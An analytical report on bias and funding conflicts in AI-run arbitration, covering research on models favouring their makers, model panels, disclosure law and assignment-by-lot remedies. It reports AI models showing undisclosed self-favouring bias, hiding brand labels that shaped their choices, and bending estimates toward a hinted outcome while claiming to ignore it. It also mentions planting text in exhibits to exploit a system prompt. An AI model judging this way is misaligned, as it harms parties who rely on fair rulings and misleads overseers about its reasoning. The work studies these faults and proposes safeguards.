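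In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) give the broadest measurement of how common the problem is, using a method they registered before collecting data. They gathered 206 damaging news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models built by those companies to discuss them. They used 25 standard requests, including questions about whether the story was accurate and whether it was a reason to regulate the company. Other models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was.

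A raw comparison of grades would mislead, because some models are kinder about everybody and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore modelled each grade as

grade = average + model + story + grader + request + θ × s

where the four middle terms adjust for how generous or harsh each of those tends to be. The last factor, s, is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, so θ measures the extra kindness a company's models show towards that company. They scaled θ so that 1 would mean complete favouritism and 0 none.

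The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. On the five-point scale, xAI's figure equals about 0.6 points and OpenAI's about 0.14. The smaller figures would rarely change the result of a one-sided case but could affect a close one.

The newest models showed the least favouritism at all four companies, although the improvement at OpenAI was negligible. Finke and Casper warn that this may be because newer models are better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the favouritism, had caused it by accident, for example by training on employees' writing, or had done nothing to produce it. The harm to a party in an arbitration would be the same in each case.

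One experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of an arbitrator. The researchers asked AI coding agents to choose the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, so a fair judge would have picked each label 25 per cent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 per cent of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26 per cent. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company's label on general questions but not on proofs. The agents never mentioned the labels in their explanations to users.

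Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both. A softer instruction, to use whatever information was appropriate for a fair assessment, worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's. A provider could likewise replace the parties' names with "Claimant" and "Respondent", although the rest of the file would often still identify a well-known company.

The same researchers found that bias can enter through a model's choice of sources. They asked models for research on whether someone should leave an interesting job for a better-paid one, and varied the two employers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15 per cent when the person was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Each citation was relevant and genuine. If an AI arbitrator selected precedents this way,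 its award would pass a check for invented sources, which is what the founders of Arbitrus.ai tested for.

A model's stated reasons may not reveal its bias. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, adding that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. An arbitrator calculating damages also makes a series of small, defensible assumptions, so bias could enter in the same way.

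Other evidence suggests that models' bias towards their makers is inconsistent. Betley and colleagues found that GPT models were neutral between companies when giving forecasts and career advice, and that Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) contrasts more directly with the labelling result. It reports an experiment in which models graded cybersecurity plans with the authors' names switched, and seeing its own name on a plan changed the score a model gave by 0.0 on average. The results probably differ because the tasks and models do, so a provider can't assume that a test on one kind of file will hold for another.

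Bias can also depend on what a model is told about itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names GPT and Gemini. Through OpenAI's API, where the model did not reliably identify itself, it favoured GPT in 53 per cent of its pairings, about the rate expected by chance. The figure was 94 per cent when one line in the system prompt told the model it was ChatGPT, and 0.2 per cent when the line told it that it was Gemini. Similar preferences appeared for companies and their chief executives and in evaluations of job candidates. Matching words is very different from judging a dispute, but the result suggests that a provider should not tell its model who made it.

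Sometimes the owner's interest seems to enter outside the model itself. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares Meta's public chatbot with the freely available version of Llama 4, the model behind it, on ten sensitive questions about Meta. The chatbot's answers were unusually evasive compared with other models' answers, but the freely available version's were not, so an auditor who tested only the underlying model would have missed the evasiveness.

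### Would a panel of models solve it?

Ast and his colleagues propose replacing the single model with a tribunal of several, or even dozens, from different makers, in the hope that the models' individual leanings will average out. Models are cheap enough to make this practical.

Suppose each model works out a sum that Ruth should pay, and its errors vary from case to case with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the model's usual error). If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance for the average of n models is

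σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When errors are independent, ρ is zero, and a panel of nine models has one-ninth of a single model's error variance, or 11 per cent. When ρ is 0.5, it has 0.5 + 0.5/9, or about 56 per cent, and adding more models would never bring that below 50 per cent. Because the typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, the panel of nine reduces it by only about a quarter. The 0.5 is an assumption, but, as with Objection's jury, overlapping training text makes independent mistakes unlikely.

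Running one model nine times would help even less. In the Polymarket study, Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 per cent of disputes. The GPT-4o search model, which agreed least with the voters, did so in 86 per cent, so taking the majority of three runs, as Wen and colleagues did, left most of its leaning intact.

The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If all nine models also favour lenders by $50, so does their average. The panel helps Ruth by making random errors smaller, because she has only one case. Alder has 4,000 cases a year, so the random errors for and against it nearly cancel out even without a panel. The shared $50 bias gives Alder $200,000 a year, and the panel does not reduce it.

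Many of the routes described above can bias every model on a panel in the same way. Nine models with the same system prompt will all put the burden of proof on the customer, and none of them will see the phone call if the admission rules exclude it. Some shared biases come from the models themselves. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models showed no detectable preference for their own writing but shared a preference for text written by models. If that carries over to legal submissions, a panel of models from nine companies could still favour Alder's machine-drafted brief over Ruth's own letter.

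A panel helps more against a bias found in only one maker's model. If one model favours the company that made it, it has one of nine votes, and the service could leave it out of any case involving that company.

Majority voting among models has had mixed results. On the insurance disputes, Pawar and colleagues had three models rate each argument and then vote. The majority picked the winner in 80 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent for the best single model with the same prompt. On the domain name disputes, the majority was right in 71 per cent of cases, against 73 per cent for the best single model. Mistral's model nearly always voted for the trademark owner and the other two leaned the same way, so voting reinforced that tendency.

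If GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Claude had voted as a panel on all 99 Lemon cases, customers would have won between four and seven. Both versions of Claude sided with the customer in four cases, which would have been enough to win. GPT-5.5 sided with the customer in only three, so its vote could have decided at most three more. At least half of the 14 customers who won before Opus 4.7 alone would have lost before the panel.

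Someone also has to choose the panel of models. A provider could test different panels on old disputes and adopt the one its largest customers liked best, much as a bond issuer can collect several ratings and publish the highest. Drawing three models at random for each case would prevent that, but whoever compiled the pool would still influence the results. If six of the nine models in a pool were as strict with customers as GPT-5.5 and three were closer to Opus 4.7, the strict models would have a majority on 77 per cent of panels.

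## What disclosure of funding achieves

Ruth can object to a tie between Alder Finance and its arbitration service only if she knows about it. Most existing disclosure rules apply to the individual who decides the case, and only a few cover the provider's finances.

### What arbitrators and parties must reveal

The American duty to disclose comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968). A painting subcontractor was claiming money for a job. Each side appointed one arbitrator, and those two chose a third, an engineering consultant in Puerto Rico. The main contractor had paid the consultant about $12,000 over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute. Nobody told the painter about these payments until after the award.

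The Court set the award aside by six votes to three. Justice Black's opinion required arbitrators to disclose "any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias". He thought courts should guard arbitrators' impartiality even more carefully than judges', because parties cannot appeal an arbitrator's rulings on law or fact. Justice White described a narrower duty to disclose a substantial interest in a firm that has done more than trivial business with a party. The Ninth Circuit later applied this test to JAMS in *Monster Energy*. According to JAMS (2012), most American courts have since required more than an appearance of bias to set an award aside.

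White also argued that disclosure should come at the outset, when the parties can reject the arbitrator or accept him knowingly, because a loser who learns of the tie afterwards can use it as a pretext to challenge the award. But in this case the painter's lawyer admitted that he probably would not have objected if he had known. Justice Fortas emphasized this in his dissent, along with the fact that nobody had accused the arbitrator of actual bias.

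In cross-border cases, lawyers often consult the International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest, which are not binding law. Under the current edition, IBA (2024), arbitrators should disclose anything that might make the parties doubt them. One example is that the same party has appointed them at least twice in three years. Axis Bank's arbitrator, with 4,155 of its cases, would have far exceeded that threshold. The guidelines also allow an outside funder with a direct economic interest in the award to be treated as the party.

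A party that does not object within 30 days of a disclosure generally loses the right to do so. Disclosure therefore protects the award as well as the parties. The painting company won in the Supreme Court because nobody had disclosed the conflict to it. If it had received a one-page notice and not objected, the award would probably have stood. Large companies have lawyers who read such notices, but Ruth may not realise that she has grounds to object, or that she has 30 days to do so.

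ICSID, the World Bank body that administers disputes between foreign investors and governments, also requires parties to name their funders. Under Rule 14 in ICSID's *Chapter II* (2024), a party must give the name and address of any outsider that has paid for its case through a donation or grant, or in return for a payment that depends on the outcome. If the funder is a company, the party must also name whoever owns and controls it. ICSID passes this notice to the other side and to the arbitrators, who need it to check for ties to the funder. The rule does not require publication.

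The terms of the funding agreement can stay private unless the tribunal orders more disclosure. Mondaq's *Third-Party Funding and Confidentiality in Investment Arbitration* describes a case against Guatemala in which the tribunal declined to order disclosure of whether the funder would cover the other side's costs. Rule 14 helps identify who is funding a litigant, but it does not cover funding for the provider.

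### What providers and rating agencies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 707* (2019) requires arbitration providers to post, at least quarterly, a searchable report on every consumer case of the past five years. For each case, the report must give the name of the business, who won and how much, how many times the business has used the provider before, the arbitrator's name and fee, and the percentage of that fee each side paid. JAMS publishes its data as a spreadsheet on its *Consumer Case Information* page. The bill's disclosure section contains no penalty for a provider that fails to publish, only a statement that the legislature intends providers to comply.

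Since 2025, California has also required disclosure of some sales activity. Under Section 1281.9 of its Code of Civil Procedure, an arbitrator in a consumer case must disclose whether the arbitration provider has solicited a party or its lawyer in the past two years. Private presentations count, as do talks about naming the provider in a company's contracts. The National Arbitration Forum had a "Vice President of Clause Placement" whose job was to hold such talks. General advertising does not count, nor does answering a company's questions about costs and rules. The law places the duty to disclose on the "person" who is to serve as arbitrator, so it is unclear who would have to do so at a service with no human arbitrator.

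*Section 1281.92* of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2023) bars a provider from handling a consumer case if it has a financial interest in a party or a party's lawyer, or if either has one in the provider. But the section does not mention investors who own part of both the provider and a party's debt collector, as Accretive's funds did.

The SEC's Rule 17g-5 is one of two main disclosure rules for American rating agencies. It requires whoever arranges a structured deal and pays for its rating to put the information the agency received on a password-protected website. Cadwalader's *Recent Changes to SEC Rating Agency Reform Impose Burdensome Requirements* explains that the site is open to agencies the arranger did not hire, but not to the public. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Overview of Rule 17g-5*, the aim is to encourage those agencies to issue their own ratings, which could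 contradict an inflated one.

A rival that did so would not be paid, and might annoy a company it hoped to win as a client. The rule also has a gap. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P Restricts Confidential Ratings to ‘Internal Use’* (2010), S&P limited its confidential ratings to issuers' internal use in September 2010, which effectively put them outside the rule. This matters because an issuer shopping for the best grade wants confidential opinions.

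The other rule requires credit rating agencies to publish their rating histories. The SEC proposed this in 2009 for outstanding issuer-paid ratings given since June 2007. Anyone can use the histories to count how often bonds with a given grade later failed.

### When a warning makes the advice worse

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked 147 students to estimate the value of six jars of coins. Some were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others received an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then made their own estimate.

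The estimators always earned more for being accurate, and so did the advisers in one group. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of these the estimator could read this in a line of large bold type under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The conflict raised the advice by $3.68 when it was hidden and by $7.68 when it was disclosed. The estimators did not discount the advice enough.

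Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less guilty about misleading someone, which they call moral licensing, or may exaggerate to offset the discount he expects. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined both mechanisms. Other experiments found that people can feel pressed to follow advice after a disclosure, because ignoring the advice would show distrust. A borrower who receives a disclosure form from the arbitrator deciding her case has a similar reason not to object.

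Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review later, more encouraging experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish bad advisers or when advisers had a reputation to protect. They doubt that these results carry over to real professions. In those experiments, the adviser often knew the narrow range containing the true value and gave a figure outside it, so the listener could later tell that he had lied. Doctors with a conflict usually believe their own advice, and nobody can prove otherwise. The same is true of an arbitrator choosing between two reasonable readings of Ruth's contract.

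Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar study, found that compulsory disclosure could make the problem worse and might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition offers little protection in consumer arbitration, where the company picks the provider, so competition rewards providers for pleasing the company.

None of these experiments involved arbitrators, so the dollar figures don't apply to arbitration. The experiments may even overstate how useful disclosure would be there, because an estimator can ignore the advice, but Ruth can't discount a binding award. She can use the information only if she gets it in time to reject the arbitrator or go to court.

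### What outsiders have done with published data

Disclosure has worked better when it reached people with the time and skill to analyse thousands of cases. Public Citizen's study of the Forum and Chandrasekher and Horton's work on repeat players used providers' published case data. The brokerage study used FINRA's public awards, and economists could compare Moody's with S&P because both published their ratings. None of this work required the parties themselves to understand the data.

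Published data rarely settle the question, as the argument over the Forum's 94 per cent showed, but they let critics and defenders argue about the same cases. They also deter in a way that a warning doesn't. A manager who has told Ruth about Alder may feel he has done his duty, but that is harder to feel if an economist may compare Alder's results with those of other lenders next year.

Required disclosure also gives prosecutors a statement they can challenge in court, as the Forum's claims of independence did in Minnesota. If a provider had to name its investors every year, leaving one out would be a false statement, which is much easier to prove than bias.

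### What the new guidance on AI asks for

Arbitration bodies have begun to issue guidance on AI, but it mostly concerns how arbitrators use the tools. Crowell & Moring's *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration Terms of Reference* (2026) reports that the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center and, more recently, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators have published guidelines on consent, disclosure, confidentiality and diligence. The law firm expects parties to begin negotiating these matters at the start of a case. They may ask which program the tribunal used, its limits and potential biases, which passages it drafted and whether a human checked them.

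Practitioners disagree about how firm the duty to disclose AI use should be. Saluja and Chatterjee (2026), in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms*, report on an August panel where Michele Sonen of the legal data company Jus Mundi said tribunals should disclose their use of AI but was wary of a mandatory rule. Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without telling the parties.

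Crowell & Moring's list of topics does not include who owns or funds the company behind the tool. The closest topic is potential biases, which a provider could address by describing its training data. The EU's AI Act classes some systems used in dispute resolution as high-risk, but the duty Crowell & Moring describes is to use relevant and representative input data. A human arbitrator could follow all of this without Ruth learning that Alder's investor owned part of the service.

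The focus on arbitrators made sense when each one chose her own software. The American Arbitration Association now chooses the model and writes its instructions, and the arbitrator who signs the award may know little about either. The International Bar Association's guidelines make arbitrators responsible for their assistants' impartiality. By analogy, an arbitrator should be able to vouch for a model that drafts her awards, which she can't do without information from the arbitration provider.

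### What an AI service would need to publish

A useful statement would cover six items, which the table sets against the four routes from money to a ruling.

| Item | Route it exposes | Who could check it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and investors above a threshold, such as 5 per cent | Ownership | Reporters and regulators, using company records | Investors' confidentiality |
| Share of income from each large customer | Fees | The provider's accountants | Commercial confidentiality |
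| Those customers' results | Fees; choice of decision-maker | Researchers; lawyers who handle many cases | Misleading win rates |
| Model and version | Choice of decision-maker; control of the rules or the model | The company that supplies the model | Cost of record-keeping |
| System prompt | Control of the rules or the model | An auditor with access to the live system | Gaming by the parties |
| Changes to any of these, with dates | All four | Researchers comparing rulings before and after | Cost of record-keeping |

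A list of shareholders in the company that engaged the Forum's arbitrators would have left out Accretive's funds, which held their stake in Forthright instead. The statement's ownership item should therefore include any business that takes a large share of the provider's income, and trace investment funds to the people who control them, as ICSID's rule does. The literally true "no" that Forthright's marketing director once suggested giving a reporter would not satisfy such a rule.

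In California, much of a provider's customer list is already public for consumer cases, though providers will object that the list is a trade secret. Anyone who counts Alder's 4,000 cases can work out its $8 million in basic fees from the Association's price list. If the provider's total income is $40 million, Alder supplies 20 per cent of it. A provider could publish each customer's share of its income in bands, such as 10 to 25 per cent, which would show roughly how much it depends on each customer without revealing exact prices. It should group related companies, since otherwise Alder could file through ten subsidiaries and appear as ten customers worth 2 per cent each.

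Results need to separate contested cases from those in which the consumer never replied, since unanswered claims can largely determine the overall win rate. California's data partly allow this, because providers must record whether a case ended by default, settlement or an award.

The strongest objection to publishing the system prompt is that parties would write for it. If the prompt instructs the model to prefer documents to recollections, Alder will file more documents. A party might even plant text in an exhibit to exploit a particular instruction. But parties have always written for published rules, and arguing to a known standard is part of a fair hearing. Secrecy would mainly disadvantage Ruth, because Alder, with 4,000 rulings a year, can work out much of a secret prompt from the results and she can't. Providers could reasonably withhold a few security instructions, such as those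 for detecting planted text, and show them to an independent auditor.

The auditor would also have to confirm that the service was using the prompt it had published. An unbiased prompt would not prove that the model was neutral. Grok 4, for example, searched for Musk's views although nothing in its instructions mentioned him.

Dated records can show a sudden change that an annual average would hide. In the Kleros experiment, customers won 14 of 99 cases under one version of Claude and five under the next. If a service made that switch halfway through a year with 2,000 similar cases, its annual report would show customers winning just under 10 per cent. Dated records would show about 14 per cent before the switch and 5 per cent after it. That gap is far too large to be chance with 1,000 cases on each side, but with only 100 it could be.

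Keeping these records should cost little for a service that already stores its cases and prompts on a computer. Staff time matters more to a start-up, and California offers a precedent for a lighter duty. It lets providers that receive funding under a particular state programme and handle fewer than 50 consumer cases a year publish their data on paper, twice a year.

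## Separating payment from the choice of decision-maker

Publishing Alder Finance's share of a provider's income would not stop Alder from taking its 4,000 cases elsewhere. A stronger remedy is to let the company keep paying but give it no say in who decides the cases. The best evidence for this remedy comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

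In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants in heavily polluting trades to hire private auditors, who would measure emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The board had the power to strike off auditors for false reports, but nobody verified the reports, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. At the textile factories that made up most of the sample, an audit should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

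Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to use a new system for two years. The system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on how well the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

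Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

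The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, where the board was most likely to act on the honest reports. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

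### Which part did the work?

Every plant in the new system had assignment by lot, the pooled fee and the repeat readings together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing four measures separately and in every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system, but not elsewhere. That suggests the bonus mattered, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. Higher pay alone probably did little, because the auditors who earned it kept misreporting at their other plants.

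Duflo and her colleagues argue that each measure depends on the others. An auditor assigned at random could still sell a plant a good report if nobody repeated the readings. If plants chose their auditors, lenient ones would still win business, even with a fixed fee and some rechecking. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for laboratory tests.

Arbitration could easily copy the assignment by lot and the fee, but not the repeat readings. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and take another reading, but no instrument can show whether Ruth's payment counts from the day it left her bank. A scheme with only the lot and the fee would be weaker than the one that worked in the experiment.

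Gujarat adopted roughly that weaker version. In 2015 it fixed auditors' fees and introduced software that assigns auditors at random, leaving neither auditors nor regulators any discretion. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that helped to fund the experiment, reports that the board had not introduced on-site rechecks four years later. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that staffing, funding or the influence of existing auditors could explain it. The brief does not report whether the state-wide system kept the gains in accuracy. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but adopted none.

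### The court that the Olympic movement pays for

In 1984, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) set up the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears disputes over doping bans, transfers and eligibility. *Twenty-Five Years of the CAS*, a law review article, records that the IOC paid all the court's costs, could change its statutes and had considerable power over who sat on it.

Elmar Gundel, a professional rider, challenged these ties after the equestrian federation suspended him over a doped horse. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), its arbitrators cut his suspension from three months to one in 1992, and he then asked Switzerland's highest court to throw out the award, arguing that CAS was not independent. The Swiss judges accepted CAS as a genuine arbitral tribunal in March 1993. But they warned that its links with the IOC, including the funding and the IOC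 president's power to appoint CAS members, could put its independence in doubt if the IOC were a party, according to Duane Morris' *The Development and Structure of the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2023).

In 1994 a new foundation, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), took over CAS's finances and appointments. The IOC, the national Olympic committees and the international federations agreed to pay a third each. No single body could then close CAS by withholding its money, but the same three groups also chose the council. According to ICAS's *2024 Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025), Olympic bodies and federations now appoint 14 of the 22 members. Those 14 appoint four more to safeguard athletes' interests, and the 18 appoint four independent members.

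The council draws up the list of arbitrators, approves the budget and rules on objections to individual arbitrators. It also elects the official who names the presiding arbitrator in appeals, and for 2023–2026 it elected the winter sports federations' appointee. John Coates, the council's president, was also a vice-president of the IOC until the 2024 Paris Olympics. An athlete who appeals against a federation's ban therefore goes before a presiding arbitrator whom a group of federations indirectly helped to choose, though none of this shows that panels favour federations.

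Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, took this complaint to the European Court of Human Rights after CAS upheld her two-year doping ban. In Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland (2018), the judges agreed that she had no real choice about arbitration and that sports bodies influenced the list of arbitrators. They held by five votes to two that this was not enough to show that CAS lacked independence, but found that CAS should have given her a public hearing. *Independence of CAS vis-à-vis its Funders and Repeat Users of its Services* (Palermo and Sokolovskaya, 2018) describes how the Swiss court also declined that year to change its view of CAS's ties to funders and regular users.

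The EU's highest court has ensured that courts outside CAS can correct some of its rulings, without changing how CAS is funded. FIFA, football's governing body, had fined the Belgian club RFC Seraing and barred it from registering new players because the club had sold an investor a share in its players' economic rights. CAS upheld the penalties. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts must be able to examine such awards in depth for compliance with the EU's fundamental rules, because FIFA had imposed arbitration on the club.

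### A board to assign rating agencies

During the debate on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board should choose the agency that gives a structured deal its first credit rating, so that issuers could no longer hire the most generous one. This was much closer to the random assignment used in Gujarat. The final Act required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary.

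In a December 2012 report, the SEC considered an assignment system, changes to the rule on sharing information with rival agencies, and other ways of paying for ratings, according to the law firm Orrick. It recommended only a roundtable discussion. The SEC never adopted an assignment system, so nobody knows how well one would have worked.

Issuers could have gone on paying under the proposal, so it needed no new source of money. Deciding how the board should choose an agency was harder. A lottery would give careless agencies as much work as careful ones, and to reward accuracy the board would have to measure it. If bonds in one grade default at 0.2 per cent a year, an agency that has rated 500 of them should see an average of one default a year. An agency that gave the same grade to bonds twice as risky would average two defaults, but the careful agency would also have two or more in about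 a quarter of years by chance. A board might need a decade to tell the two agencies apart, and by then they would have changed their methods.

### Ombudsmen paid by levy and case fee

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service rules on complaints against banks, insurers and lenders. Consumers pay nothing, and the firms covered by the service cannot choose another one. The service's own staff decide the cases, so neither side picks the decision-maker. From April 2026 the firms together pay a compulsory levy of £86 million, and a firm normally pays £680 for each case, according to the service.

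Since 2025 the service has also charged claims companies and other professional representatives a fee that depends on the result. If the consumer wins, the representative pays £80 and the firm pays £680. If the firm wins, the representative pays £260 and the firm pays £500. The service receives £760 either way, so its decision-makers have no financial reason to prefer one side. The English statute of 1388 had a similar effect because it took money from losing prosecutors as well as losing defendants.

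The service does have a financial interest in the number of cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget 2026/27* forecasts 266,500 resolved cases. If each brought in £680, case fees would come to about £181 million and the levy would supply just under a third of the total. A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026) reports nearly 306,000 new complaints in 2024/25 and an expected 199,000 in 2026/27, a difference worth about £73 million at £680 each. The service can't gain much by pleasing one bank, but it could gain by interpreting its remit broadly, or by ruling for consumers often enough to keep complaints coming. A larger levy and smaller case fees would weaken that incentive.

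### Limits on who may own a rating agency

The EU has restricted ownership instead of payment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) bars an investor with at least 5 per cent of one rating agency from holding 5 per cent or more of another, unless both agencies belong to the same group. Investors who already held such stakes had until June 2014 to comply, according to ESMA (2023), the EU's markets supervisor.

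This cap keeps rival agencies' opinions separate, but it would not have applied to the two shareholders who owned parts of both Moody's and the companies it rated. For such overlaps, the regulation requires an agency to disclose when a shareholder owns at least 5 per cent of both the agency and a rated company, and bars it from rating the company if both stakes reach 10 per cent. A shareholder with 9 per cent of an agency worth $10 billion has a $900 million stake and can still own any share of a rated company without triggering the ban.

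Ownership caps also miss indirect links. A cap on shares in providers and parties would have allowed Accretive's arrangement with the National Arbitration Forum, because Accretive's funds had invested in the Forum's business partner and a collection agency rather than in the Forum or a party.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the same regulation limits how long one agency can rate certain complex deals built from earlier deals. When the limit is reached, the issuer must change agencies, but it still chooses the next one, so agencies that hope to be chosen have a reason to give generous ratings.

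### Who would choose the model

An AI arbitration service that doesn't let the parties choose the model must decide who compiles the list of models and how to assign one to each case. Economists who studied brokerage disputes estimated that investors would receive larger awards if neither side helped choose the arbitrator, but no comparable estimate exists for AI.

A board independent of the parties and the model makers could publish a test, such as extracting dates and sums correctly from loan files, and fix the pass mark before any model takes the test. Every version that passed would go on the list. This is safer than letting the board pick, say, nine of 15 passing versions, since it could choose ones that were strict with borrowers. The list would stay fixed for a year, and an updated version would have to pass the test again.

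The provider must also be unable to repeat a draw it dislikes. After both sides had filed, it could select a model by applying a published formula to the case number and that evening's public lottery result. Anyone who knew the case number could check the selection. A lender could still withdraw after an unfavourable draw and file again, so a refiled case should keep its original model.

Choosing the model by lot would not make Ruth's result predictable. Customers won 14, 5 or 3 of the 99 Lemon disputes, depending on which of three models decided. If Lemon had drawn one of the three at random for each dispute, customers would have won about seven on average, and two people with the same complaint could have got opposite answers. But Lemon would have gained nothing from knowing which model was strictest.

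If a model's maker provides free computing, it becomes a funder with an interest in keeping its model on the list, and it may one day be a party to a case. At a hypothetical $20 a case, a service with 10,000 cases a year would spend $200,000 on computing, which is a small amount to pay to avoid this conflict. The money should come from the same fund as the salaries, and the lender should not supply the computers either.

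### What a provider loses when its largest customer leaves

Suppose a provider decides those 10,000 cases a year, and 4,000 of them come from Alder. Staff, security and outside checks cost $2 million a year regardless of the number of cases. Computing and a human reviewer's time add $100 a case, so the annual budget is $3 million.

Under direct fees, the lender pays $300 per case, and Alder pays $1.2 million a year. If Alder leaves, the provider saves $400,000 in computing and review but is still $800,000 short. That equals eight salaries of $100,000, and the employees who might lose their jobs know that Alder's fees pay for them.

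Instead, all lenders can cover the $2 million through a pooled levy, each paying in proportion to how much it lends, and pay a separate fee of $100 for each case. If Alder does a quarter of the lending, it pays a $500,000 levy and $400,000 in case fees. If it sends its cases elsewhere, the provider loses only the case fees, which it no longer needs. This works only if Alder must keep paying the levy. If membership is voluntary and Alder leaves, the provider is $500,000 short, and the remaining lenders' levies would have to rise by a third.

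With a locked endowment, funders put $75 million into a trust and can't take the money back, and the provider spends 4 per cent of it a year. Alder's departure costs the provider nothing and saves it $400,000.

| Funding | Income lost if Alder leaves | Costs saved | Result for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee of $300 a case | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $800,000 short |
| Compulsory levy plus $100 a case | $400,000 | $400,000 | No change |
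| Voluntary levy plus $100 a case | $900,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 short |
| Locked endowment, no case fee | None | $400,000 | $400,000 better off |

The compulsory levy and the endowment mean the provider no longer depends on Alder's money, but Alder's borrowers benefit only if their cases stay with that provider. Otherwise Alder can switch to one that still needs its fees, and later borrowers like Ruth will face an arbitrator with the old incentive to favor Alder. Protecting them would require a rule that randomly assigns each lender's cases among several certified providers, as Gujarat does with plants and auditors. Alder could then no longer take its cases elsewhere, and even fees from lenders would do much less harm if a pool collected them at a fixed rate.

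### Cost, capture and exhausted funds

Firms that can't leave a service can't punish it for waste. Brown's *FOS to cut case fee costs and levy bill by £60m* reported that the Financial Ombudsman Service cut its case fee by £100 to £650 for 2024/25. Two years later the fee rose again, and the levy went up from £70 million to £86 million, according to Credit Connect's *FOS launches consultation to increase levy* (2025). The levy rose 23 per cent, but the service also planned to resolve 23 per cent more cases and to save £22 million, or 8 per cent of its operating costs, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS consults on plans and budget for 2026 2027* (2025). A service without competitors can keep costs in check if it has to publish its cost per case and defend its budget in public. Competition doesn't always provide good value either. In Gujarat it had driven the price of an audit below the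 cost of taking the measurements.

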